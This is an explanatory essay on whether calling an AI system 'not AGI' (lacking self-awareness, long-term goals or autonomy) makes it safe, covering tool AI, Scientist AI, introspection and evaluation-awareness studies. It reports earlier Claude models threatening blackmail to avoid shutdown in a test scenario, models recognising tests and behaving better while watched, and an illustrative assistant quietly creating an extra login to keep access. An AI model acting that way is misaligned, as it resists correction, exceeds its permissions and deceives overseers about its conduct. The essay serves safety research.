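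A head teacher can infer from a rough term like "AGI" that change will probably reach every subject at about the same time, so it makes little sense to leave the matter to the computing department. But to decide whether to keep marking essays written at home, the head teacher has to know whether an assistant can write a passable one. A vague term can also be good enough for a warning but a poor basis for reassurance. Schools lose some time and money if they prepare for AGI and it turns out not to have arrived. A customer who removes the checks on an assistant because its maker says it isn't AGI is relying on a boundary that the maker was free to choose.

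## How architecture proposals place themselves outside AGI

Some researchers treat AGI as broad ability plus some further property, such as the power to act without permission. They propose a system that has the ability but lacks the property, so it falls outside their definition of AGI. If most of the danger comes from the further property, such a system could do much of an AGI's useful work at far lower risk.

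Whether a system with no goals of its own falls outside AGI depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues count only ability, so they would still class such a system as AGI if it had every ability on their list. Most people who propose such systems don't dispute that. They say their system is not an *agent*, and few say it is not AGI. The two claims are easy to confuse because much writing on AI risk uses "AGI" to mean a single, very capable agent.

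### Tools and services

Holden Karnofsky set out an influential early version in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of superhuman AI. He objected, among other things, that the group pictured advanced AI as an agent and overlooked the possibility of a very powerful tool. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does but only displays them, and the driver decides whether to follow one.

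Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as one step in a program. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows people the result in a form they can use, with the likely consequences and other good options. Programmers can normally separate the calculation from the action, so he thought they could make even an extremely capable system only display its results, and that this would be much safer than letting it act. He called such a system "tool-AGI", so he was not claiming that it fell short of AGI.

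Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that a display is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A driver can check a route because everyone knows what a good route is. A plan for ending a disease might have thousands of steps and many consequences, and the system would have to choose which consequences to mention. It could leave out a terrible side effect without intending to deceive. This is a serious problem for plans that nobody can check, but people can check routes, contracts and much other office work reasonably well.

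In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) replaces the single powerful tool with a large collection of services, a model he calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Each service does one kind of task, such as translating documents or designing a part. A translation service may need extensive knowledge of medicine, law and slang, but its task is finished when it returns the translated page. Instead of one office assistant, a company might use separate services for drafting contracts, checking them and planning deliveries.

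The collection becomes general because one of its services develops new services. When the company adopts unfamiliar accounting software, it can order a service for that too. Services can also automate the tasks that make up AI research, so AI technology could improve at an accelerating rate without any agent that rewrites itself. In this model, people may order agents as one kind of product, but progress doesn't depend on them.

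Drexler proposes AI services that together cover the full range of ability without a unified agent. His report's subtitle describes these services "as General Intelligence", but he mostly uses "AGI" for the agents he considers unnecessary. A complete set of services might still count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, but probably not under its 2019 contract with Microsoft, which required AGI to be a single system.

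Drexler claims that this arrangement gives people more ways to control AI, without claiming that it solves the problem of control. He warns that services could help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build, and that researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging. Such behaviour could emerge if a company had one service that forecasts sales, another that sets prices and a third that orders stock, and an employee connected them so that each acted on the others' results. Each service would still have a bounded task, but the three together would pursue higher sales week after week.

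### Limits on ability and scope

Karnofsky and Drexler both leave a system's abilities intact and restrict how it uses them. Conjecture, a London AI company, proposed restricting the abilities too. In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), its founders Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour aimed to build systems whose limits developers could predict, and contrasted this with building an aligned AGI directly.

A cognitive emulation would copy the logical steps of human reasoning without simulating a brain. Its developers would use as little unexplained neural-network computation as they could, and design the rest of the system so that people could follow how it reached a result. It would play chess well for the same reasons a person does. Leahy and Alfour argue that people have long experience of what human minds can and can't do, and that this experience wouldn't help them with a system that reasoned in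 an alien and superhuman way.

The emulation proposal excludes opaque and superhuman thinking, but not necessarily agency, since people reason about how to reach their goals and a faithful emulation might do the same. It is also more a research direction than a design for a specific machine. If developers succeeded, an emulation of a good chemist would have limits that people could understand, but it would know what a good chemist knows, and its owner could run a thousand copies.

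In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, describes very advanced AI that always works in people's service, concentrates on particular problems and stays within limits. He contrasts it with an unbounded, highly autonomous system. His examples include medical diagnosis and clean energy, where he wants AI to perform far beyond the human level.

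Suleyman uses the word "superintelligence", so he isn't claiming that the system is safe because it lacks ability. He also wants an AI companion that would help anyone learn and work, which is hard to call narrow. The essay describes a company's intentions but no mechanism that would keep the system within its limits, so a customer who trusts it is mostly trusting Microsoft to keep choosing those limits.

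### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed of these designs, a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. The paper describes it as a machine with "no built-in situational awareness and no persistent goals".

The proposed system has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and gives more weight to those that fit the data well and take few words or symbols to state. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true, as a weighted average over the theories. Suppose two theories explain everything known about a new solvent. One has a weight of 60% and implies a 1% chance that the solvent damages the liver. The other has a weight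 of 40% and implies a 50% chance. The inference machine should return 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 50%, or 20.6%, whereas a network that had settled on the more likely theory would return 1%.

The design also changes what the system learns from text. A language model learns to continue text as people would, so it may pick up their aims, including the wish to stay alive, along with their knowledge. A Scientist AI would record that someone wrote a sentence and treat whether it is true as a separate unknown. If a novel contains a robot that begs its owner not to switch it off, the system has to explain why an author would write that but has no reason to imitate the robot.

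Bengio and colleagues say that an agent needs three things, each of which comes in degrees:

- intelligence, which is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it;
- affordances, which are the ways it can affect the world;
- goal-directedness, which is a preference for some outcomes over others.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and affordances to pose the dangers of an agent that escapes human control, so removing any one of the three would prevent most of those dangers. A brilliant person who is completely paralysed and can't communicate, for example, has intelligence and goals but no affordances. Their proposal keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and, as a second precaution, limits the affordances to answering questions with probabilities.

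"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" calls its proposed system, Scientist AI, "non-agentic" and doesn't argue that it is safe because it falls short of AGI. The paper uses "AGI" for AI with intelligence comparable to a human's and "agentic AGIs" for those that are agents, so a sufficiently capable Scientist AI would itself be an AGI. The proposal may even require one, because Scientist AI is meant to check the actions of other AI systems, and the paper says the checker must be at least as capable as the system it checks.

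Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has since developed the safety argument further. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, focus on the part that estimates probabilities, which they call the Predictor. "Disinterested" means that it has no stake in the effects of its predictions. They try to ensure this by training it on a fixed dataset, so that nothing the Predictor causes after its release can influence the training that produced it. For example, a developer might release two versions of a share-price forecaster and find that one is more accurate because traders follow its advice. Selecting that version would reward it for moving the market, so the rules forbid that choice. The developer may add the new prices to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

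Bengio and colleagues then ask how likely this training is to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They define a dangerous Predictor as one that would cause a specified serious harm with more than an allowed probability, even with a safety check on its answers. Their main result is

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of possible Predictors that score about equally well on the training objective, before training favours some over others. C_bad is the largest factor by which training might increase that share. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

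Those numbers are only an illustration, and the result is reassuring only if the real ones are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because a major harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, which few Predictors would give by chance. They expect C_bad to be small because training never rewards the harm. Both expectations seem reasonable, but they are the uncertain part of the argument, because a tendency to mislead might accompany a feature that training favours for other reasons. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the case rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

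The argument covers a Predictor that develops hidden goals, but not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor. One step has to separate "someone wrote this" from "this is true". The paper states what that step must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. In July 2026, Nvidia donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) called essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

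The 2025 paper recommended leaving the AI out of questions where possible, or asking it to assume that its answers would have no effect. The 2026 Predictor can forecast what will happen if people receive its answer, so it may have to represent facts about its own use, which affects the claim about self-awareness. Bengio and colleagues now rely mainly on the Predictor's indifference to the consequences of its answers, and much less on its ignorance of them.

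### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, says that the systems he prefers are not AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability), and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In full AGI, all three match or exceed those of the best humans.

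If each property is either high or low, only one of the eight possible combinations is AGI. Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable but avoids that combination. He thinks society could govern the risks of Tool AI as it governs those of other powerful technologies, whereas AGI could replace people altogether.

More than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries adopted the same scheme after meeting in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. In their report, they credit Aguirre's essay for a diagram of the three properties and give examples of systems that lack at least one. AlphaFold is highly intelligent about protein shapes but neither autonomous nor general. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and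 intelligent, but they think it would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control because it could only drive.

The participants turned the three properties into three lines of research:

- To limit autonomy, developers can confine an agent to a closed environment, so that a mistake can't delete a company's files.
- To limit generality, they can try to remove knowledge of a dangerous subject from a model through what researchers call machine unlearning.
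- To limit intelligence, they can use a weaker model when a task doesn't need a stronger one.

This makes "not AGI" something engineers can aim for and, to some extent, test. But the limits may be easy to undo. According to the Singapore report, even unlearning methods designed to resist tampering withstood only a few hundred steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. A weaker model can also contribute to harm if a user splits a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions.

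The Singapore report's glossary gives a second definition of AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and adds that this *implies* a high degree of autonomy. If so, nobody could build the full ability without the autonomy, because managing a project for a month without supervision is itself part of human cognitive work. The diagram, however, treats autonomy as something a developer can reduce separately. Both can be right up to a point. For example, an assistant that has to wait for a manager's approval may be able to work autonomously even though it isn't permitted to.

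Aguirre also wants developers of systems that combine all three properties to face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. More limited systems would get some protection from it. This would give developers a good reason to stay outside the overlap, but also a reason to argue that they were outside it, and "high" autonomy is at least as open to argument as the charter's "highly autonomous".

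Calling a system "not AGI" in this sense also doesn't specify which property it lacks. The program that only breaks into banks is autonomous and intelligent but narrow, so it is outside the overlap, as AlphaFold is. Aguirre partly allows for this by asking that every tool be as controllable as its capability requires. Much of the safety depends on that extra condition, and a developer could satisfy the definition of "not AGI" without meeting it.

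### The proposals and the four criteria

Developers who say that a system is safe because it is not AGI tend to say it lacks self-awareness, long-term goals, autonomy or the ability to change its own weights. The table shows which of these properties the proposals use to distinguish their designs from AGI.

| Proposal | What it is contrasted with | Self-awareness | Long-term goals | Autonomy | Changing its own weights |
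|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | An agent; he calls it "tool-AGI" | Not used | Nothing that it acts to maximise | Shows options and does not carry them out | Not used |
| Comprehensive AI Services | A single AGI agent | Not used | Bounded tasks in place of broad goals | Agents are optional products | Considered unnecessary, not ruled out |
| Cognitive Emulation | A directly aligned AGI | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used |
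| Scientist AI | An agent | No built-in situational awareness | No persistent goals | Output limited to probabilities | Not used |
| Humanist superintelligence | An unbounded, highly autonomous system | Not used | Not used | Limited | Not used |
| Aguirre's Tool AI | AGI | Not used | Not used | One of three properties a developer can limit | Not used |

None of these proposals excludes all four properties, and no other well-known design seems to. The Scientist AI comes closest, excluding three if situational awareness counts as self-awareness. Its fixed training data prevents the Predictor from learning from its own effects during a training run, but Bengio and colleagues present this as protection against hidden goals, and they expect later versions to train on more data. A company that cites the absence of all four properties is therefore combining features of several designs and would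 need its own argument that the combination is safe.

Aguirre says that current AI systems already have self-awareness and continual learning to some extent, and that developers probably know how to improve both. If he is right, a product that lacks these abilities today may have them in its next version.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that it would be hard to keep tool AIs from becoming agents, partly because a system that has to wait for a person is slower and more expensive than one that acts on its own. If the office assistant proposes 200 delivery changes a day and a manager needs three minutes to check each, checking them all takes ten hours. The company can hire another manager, approve changes without reading them, or let the assistant make them itself. A competitor that chooses the last option will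 have lower costs as long as nothing goes wrong.

Gwern's other reason is that agency improves thinking. Choosing which data to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up are all actions, even if they affect nothing outside the computer. A system that learns to make these choices well should make better predictions than one that passively processes whatever it receives. If so, a developer who removes all agency from a system also removes some of its intelligence.

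Drexler disagrees about the economic pressure, at least for the most important decisions. He accepts that speed favours handing tactical tasks such as financial trading to machines. But a company's leaders don't need to choose its strategy in a fraction of a second, and he sees little competitive incentive for them to hand over that choice. This is a good reason to doubt that machines will make every decision, but it is less reassuring if thousands of quick tactical decisions add up to a strategy that no one chose, as they might with the linked sales services.

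Developments since then mostly support Gwern on the economics. The participants in the Singapore meeting found that companies released many more agents in 2025 and gave them more autonomy. Not every tool will necessarily become an agent, since people still use route planners that only display routes, and a law such as Aguirre's could make agents more expensive. But even the designers of non-agentic systems face this economic pressure. LawZero says its current research directions include agentic extensions of the Scientist AI.

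Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer to the argument about thinking. In the 2025 paper, a Scientist AI would help choose experiments by estimating how much each would reduce the uncertainty between competing theories. People would carry out the experiments, so the AI would influence what it learned next without controlling a laboratory. They warn that such a system might favour tampering with the source of its information, and want to exclude such tampering from the experiments it may propose. The 2026 rule against feedback from deployment may also make a system improve more slowly than a rival that learns continually from the results of its own actions, which is the kind of advantage Gwern had in mind.

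The 2025 paper also describes how agency could return unintentionally. Predictions can affect what they predict. Suppose the system publishes a 90% chance that a bank will fail. Customers will rush to withdraw their money, and the bank will fail. If the system publishes 5% instead, the bank will almost certainly survive. Either forecast would turn out about right, so a system trained only to be accurate would in effect choose whether the bank failed. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. A second copy of the system could then judge whether publishing the forecast would do harm.

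Contradictory questions leave a similar gap. A conditional probability is the probability that two things are both true, divided by the probability of the condition. If the condition is impossible, the calculation is zero divided by zero, so the training objective permits any answer. A hidden goal could influence which answer the system gives without making it less accurate by its own standard. The proposed remedy is to reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely unlikely.

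A theory in the world model might also contain an agent with aims of its own. Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for short theories to make this unlikely, because each extra bit in a theory halves its initial weight. Ten bits of hidden instructions would reduce that weight by a factor of 1,024. This penalty helps only if the instructions make the theory longer, and Bengio and colleagues say the threat needs more research.

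The easiest way to restore agency is to ask the Scientist AI what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, describe the result in the next question and repeat. This works even if the system functions as designed, and an ordinary scaffold could automate every step. The Scientist AI would keep no memory between questions and would still return only probabilities, but the user would have an agent with a lasting goal and up-to-date knowledge of its situation. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to block questions and answers that carry too much risk. They acknowledge that preventing users from running an unguarded copy also requires security around the system, laws and international agreements.

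## Self-awareness as a criterion

A company that says its office assistant has no self-awareness could mean that the assistant has no conscious experience, that it has no model of itself (such as a record of what it can do and which tools it has), that it can't report its own internal states, or that it lacks situational awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) defines situational awareness as a model's ability to understand its own nature and context. A system can have some of these without the others. For example, an assistant with no conscious experience might still work out that an examiner wrote the request it received.

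People who define AGI disagree about whether it needs self-awareness, consciousness or sentience. In *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, a survey of the field, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) include "a degree of self-awareness" among an AGI's abilities. They assign consciousness to strong AI, which they treat as a different goal, but later call sentience essential for general intelligence. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) lists self-awareness and consciousness as optional and doubts that anyone knows how to assess them in a program. He also thinks today's neural networks are poor candidates for AGI, but he doesn't conclude that they are harmless. The definitions by Morris et al. and Hendrycks et al. grade performance and leave out self-awareness, so the company's statement could be true of a system that either definition counts as AGI.

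| Sense | Do definitions of AGI require it? | How to test for it | Would its absence lower risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious experience | Rarely; Mumuni and Mumuni call sentience essential | No agreed test | Little reason to think so |
| A model of itself | Some do; Goertzel and Pennachin expect self-understanding | Compare what it predicts about itself with what it does | Partly, but it would also know less about its limits |
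| Reporting internal states | Not by name; the metacognition in DeepMind's ten faculties comes close | Change a state and see whether the report changes | Unclear; developers would lose a possible way to check it |
| Situational awareness | Not by name, though a broadly able system would probably have it | See whether it can tell tests from real use | Yes, mainly by making test results more trustworthy |

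### Experience and harm

The inference that a system is safe because it lacks subjective experience is the weakest of the four. A program doesn't need feelings to break into a bank's computers. Computer viruses do damage, and almost nobody thinks they have experiences.

A machine without feelings can still carry out a malicious instruction or pursue a badly chosen target. A defender of the criterion might reply that such a machine would lack the fear, resentment and ambition that cause much of the harm people do, which may be true. Mumuni and Mumuni suggest, however, that sentience might even make a system safer, because a sentient system could recognise what others experience and take that into account. This is speculative, since people who feel a great deal can also be cruel, but it means that we can't assume an unfeeling machine is the safer one.

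The company couldn't offer a test result to support its claim either. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, the capacity to have experiences, from access consciousness. A thought is access-conscious if its owner can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. Researchers can test for those functions, but Anthropic doubts that any experiment could settle whether a model has experiences. The answer would matter a great deal for how people should treat the model, which is a different question from whether it is dangerous.

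### A model of oneself

A model of oneself is easier to define and to check. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes an agent that keeps a record of its identity, goals, abilities, limits and history. The agent consults this record before acting and updates it from evidence afterwards. Because a language model's account of itself may be wrong, separate software writes the most important entries, taking permissions from signed files and estimates of ability from test results. An evaluator can then compare the agent's statements about itself with facts that someone else has verified. Yang does not claim that such an agent would have experiences, and the design has not yet been built.

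Language models also acquire some self-knowledge without being designed to. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes earlier work in which researchers trained models to make risky choices. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models called themselves risk-seeking.

The best argument for the criterion concerns self-preservation. To resist a shutdown for its own sake, a system would seem to need to recognise that an event will stop it, and to have some reason to avoid that. A system that doesn't represent itself can't recognise this. If such a system is a company's planning software and reads an email saying that the company will retire the software on Friday, it can't tell that the email is about itself.

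An Anthropic test gives this argument some support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Researchers examined the model's internal activity as it read and found that the shutdown notice activated patterns for "threat" and "survival", while the emails about the affair activated "leverage" and "blackmail". Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this scenario, though Sonnet 4.5 never did in the normal version. A model that couldn't connect the notice with itself, or at least with the character it was playing, would have less reason to treat the notice as a threat. But many people reading the same story would also think of survival, so the pattern doesn't show that the model wanted to survive.

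One problem with relying on this is that a system might protect itself without any concept of itself. Suppose a delivery planner earns a reward for each parcel delivered, and in training a certain message always comes just before deliveries stop. The planner could learn to block the message the same way it learns to avoid a flooded road.

The other problem with this criterion is that a self-model is easy to supply and often useful. An assistant needs to know which tools and permissions it has, so the developer usually puts this information in its instructions, and a customer can add more. An assistant that doesn't know it is bad at Portuguese tax law may fill in a tax form when it should ask for help. A developer could sensibly withhold some facts, such as when a newer version will replace the assistant, but it would be hard to make a good assistant while withholding everything.

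### Reporting internal states

Language models learn from a huge number of human descriptions of inner life, so they can write convincing ones without examining anything. Lindsey therefore sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection:

- The report is accurate.
- It would have been different if the internal state had been different.
- The state affects the report inside the model, and the model doesn't just infer it from text it has already written.
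- The model registers the state as a state of its own before putting it into words.

A model that calls itself a "transformer-based language model" meets the first condition but may fail the second, because it may only be repeating a sentence from its training.

To test the second condition, Lindsey changed a model's internal state directly. He recorded the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about a word such as "bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words. This left a pattern that roughly represents bread. In new conversations, he told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

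Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials at the best settings. Without an injection, the models Anthropic had released to customers never falsely claimed to detect one in 100 trials. In the successful trials, the model reported the injection before it had mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own text. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't produce more yeses, so a general bias towards "yes" is unlikely to explain the results. The experiment gives good evidence that the first three conditions are sometimes met, but Lindsey says it doesn't directly demonstrate the fourth.

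Later work suggests that the ability is quite limited. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on large open-source models, which could detect an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably identify it. That seems more like a general alarm than like looking inward. In a 2026 study for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Macar and colleagues found no such detection in models that had only learned to predict text. It appeared during the later training that turns them into assistants.

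In July 2026, Anthropic reported a more general structure in *A global workspace in language models* and the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. They call the collection of patterns the J-space. Only a few dozen concepts are active in it at a time, and they make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity.

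The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently, and the pattern for "soccer" appeared. When they replaced it with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. In another test, they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude normally answers 8, but after they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the J-space, it answered 6. When they deleted the active contents of the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

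These results resemble global workspace theory, which holds that information in the human brain becomes consciously accessible when a small shared channel broadcasts it to many specialised systems. Anthropic treats them as evidence about access consciousness, not about experience. The distinction matters in one of its experiments, where deleting the J-space made Claude's descriptions of what it is like to be Claude flat and mechanical, but did the same to its descriptions of what an imagined person was feeling. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) was similarly cautious about the injection tests, stating that they "don't tell us whether Claude" might be conscious.

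*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out a further limit of such experiments. If researchers alter an internal pattern and the model's report changes, they have shown that the report depends on the pattern, but not that the pattern depends on the state the report describes. Similarly, a mechanic can move a fuel gauge's needle by sending a current through the gauge, without learning whether there is any fuel in the tank.

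A model that could reliably report its own states might explain its decisions and indicate when it is uncertain, but Lindsey thinks it might also become better at deception. It's therefore unclear whether a customer should want a model without this ability. The success rate is about 20% on an artificial task, so the ability can't yet be relied on for explanations. A model without it could still deceive, because deception doesn't require accurate introspection.

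### Recognising a test

Situational awareness matters most directly for safety because a system that recognises a test may behave differently during the test. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Rudolf Laine and colleagues, 2024) covers seven components of this ability, one of which requires a model to say whether a short excerpt came from a test or from real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) has since tried this with whole conversations and recent models. It has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether the user seems to want a practical task done or to measure the model's performance. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

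The twelve models tested had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, 0.89, which means it would give a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation about 89% of the time. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures probably overstate how often a model would consider the question unprompted. The models' answers might also have been dishonest. The choice of transcripts also matters, since every judge rated real conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models. The exact ranking is therefore less certain than the finding that all twelve models do much better than chance.

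Some models remark, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from doing so in 20% of cases to 80% over its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model made such remarks so often.

But a model may recognize a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues compared the internal activity of six open-weight models after prompts saying they were talking to a real user and after prompts saying they were talking to an AI evaluator. In every model, the difference provided a signal that separated benchmark questions from ordinary conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test questions gave no sign that it knew about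 the test. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chat in subject and style, so the signal may partly reflect those differences. Even so, a developer can't conclude that a model mistakes a test for real use just because it doesn't mention the test.

Anthropic's blackmail scenario suggests that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off the patterns for such words and reran the scenario, this time the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Switching off patterns is crude and might have disturbed other reasoning too, but the result makes the model's earlier good behaviour weaker evidence of how it would act outside a test.

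Suppose the office assistant recognises 80% of the company's tests and behaves perfectly in those, but does something harmful in 10% of the requests it believes are real. In 1,000 tests, it will mistake 200 for real requests and misbehave in 20, so the company will measure a rate of 2%. If it correctly recognises real use, customers will see a rate of 10%. Tests can also overstate the rate of harm, since a model may misbehave in a test because it has worked out that nothing real is at stake.

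A developer who could show that a system lacked situational awareness would strengthen its case, because the system's test results would be better evidence. The Scientist AI is meant to lack situational awareness by design. Showing this would be much harder for an assistant that reads the company's email, knows the date and can search the web for its own name. Lacking situational awareness would also remove only one source of error in the tests. If accurate tests showed that the assistant could help someone attack a bank, that risk would remain even if the assistant knew nothing about its situation.

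### What a model says about itself

Customers who ask an assistant whether it is self-aware may get an answer that its training produced. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, a paper written with Claude, argues that AI companies train their models to deny having consciousness or feelings. The study covers 4,595 conversations with 115 models. DeTure concludes that a model with this training can't be trusted to describe its intentions or safety either. *Who Put the I in AI?* accepts only the narrower claim that a statement is poor evidence about experience when training has produced that very statement.

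A model's denial that it is self-aware is weak evidence if its training makes the denial about equally likely either way. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that an assistant is self-aware in some sense, and that because of its training, the assistant would deny this 98% of the time if it were self-aware and 99% of the time if it weren't. After hearing the denial, the customer should lower the estimate only to about 49.7%. The same reasoning applies to a model that claims to have feelings because its developer trained it to play a character who has them.

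None of this shows that the denials are false. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked open-weight models of various sizes more than a hundred questions about consciousness, and the models consistently denied being sentient. The researchers then used classifiers trained on the models' internal activity to look for a hidden belief to the contrary, and found no clear evidence of one. This is better evidence than the answers alone because it lowers the chance that the models "believe" one thing and say another. But training could have shaped the models' beliefs along with their answers, and those beliefs could be wrong even if the answers sincerely express them.

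When a model outputs "I am not self-aware", the statement is usually about feelings, which may not be what matters to the customer. Even if the statement is true, the model could still recognise most of the tests its developer relies on to claim that the model is safe.

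## Long-term goals as a criterion

Many arguments that AGI would be dangerous describe a system that pursues one aim for months or years and gathers power along the way. A developer who says that an assistant has no long-term goals is denying that it is such a system. But the denial could mean any of these things:

- The system has no goal beyond the answer it is producing.
- It may work towards a goal for days, but no goal lasts from one session to the next.
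- It pursues only goals that people have given it.
- Its behaviour shows no stable preferences, such as a consistent tilt towards one kind of outcome.

A system can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

| System | Goal beyond one answer | Goal that lasts between sessions | Chooses its own goals | Stable preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that forgets each conversation but favours its maker's products | No | No | No | Yes |
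| Agent that works for a week on one job and then loses its memory | Yes | No | Only sub-goals | Depends on training |
| Assistant that reads a saved to-do list every morning | Yes | Yes | Only sub-goals | Depends on training |
| Agent told to find useful projects and start them | Yes | Depends on its memory | Yes | Depends on training |

The chatbot in the first row could steer a million customers the same way. The combined effect might look like a long-term plan, although the chatbot retains nothing between conversations.

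The entry "only sub-goals" matters because some definitions of AGI require a system to have motives of its own. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf. By that definition, a system that only serves other people's goals isn't AGI. Minai also argues that a user can set the final goal, but the agent has to work out the sub-goals as it goes along, because nobody can foresee every situation. That seems right. A robot waiter has to decide to wipe up a spill that nobody mentioned, though it doesn't need to want to be a waiter. So a developer might truthfully say that an assistant never chooses its final goals, but if the assistant does complicated work, the developer could hardly say that it sets no goals at all.

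### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues only because it helps the system reach another goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals, such as acquiring power, help with almost any final goal. Their argument doesn't require the final goal to be long-term or chosen by the system.

Suppose a manager tells the office assistant on Monday to check a year's invoices by the end of Friday. The assistant needs access to the accounts all week, and each day there is a 10% chance that it loses access, for example because someone changes a password, and can't finish. Its chance of finishing is therefore 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it quietly creates a second login on Monday and cuts the daily risk to 1%, its chance rises to 95%. A system that picks the plan most likely to succeed will create the login, even though it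 has no goal that extends past Friday. A rule against new logins helps only if the system gives the rule more weight than the extra 36 percentage points.

The same system has much less reason to get a second login for a one-hour job. If the daily risk is spread evenly over eight hours, the second login raises its chance of finishing by only about one percentage point. Shorter tasks therefore weaken the incentive, except when the system lacks something it needs to do the job at all. In that case, even a one-hour task gives it a strong reason to get what it needs.

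### Role architectures and language agents

Drexler's earlier report proposed many separate services in place of a single agent, and *Role Architectures* (2023) applies a similar idea to language models. He argues that these models have "no inherent goals". Training a model to predict the next word doesn't reward it for receiving easy text instead of hard text, so the training gives the model no reason to prefer one state of the world to another. He concludes that intelligence doesn't require goals.

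Drexler proposes giving such models separate roles in a larger process. One model might suggest plans for a new warehouse, another might criticise them, and a person would choose between them. Models would carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a review after each. Every task would normally start from the same fixed model and leave no memory behind. Drexler expects models to make serious mistakes occasionally, so he wants little to depend on any one proposal or action.

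His argument about training applies to models that have only learned to predict text. In a footnote, he acknowledges that further training on human feedback could create strong preferences in the model itself, and commercial assistants usually get such training. He also warns that language models have "easily-elicited goals", because they can play any character in their training text, including a machine that seeks power. Some jobs need memory that lasts between tasks, which breaks the separation he relies on.

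The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini expect people to build agents anyway and argue that language models make them safer. A language agent, as they use the term, keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in files of ordinary text and calls a language model to work out what to do next. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose characters each start with a written backstory. One of them, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election, which anyone can read in his file, and spends the day asking people to vote for him.

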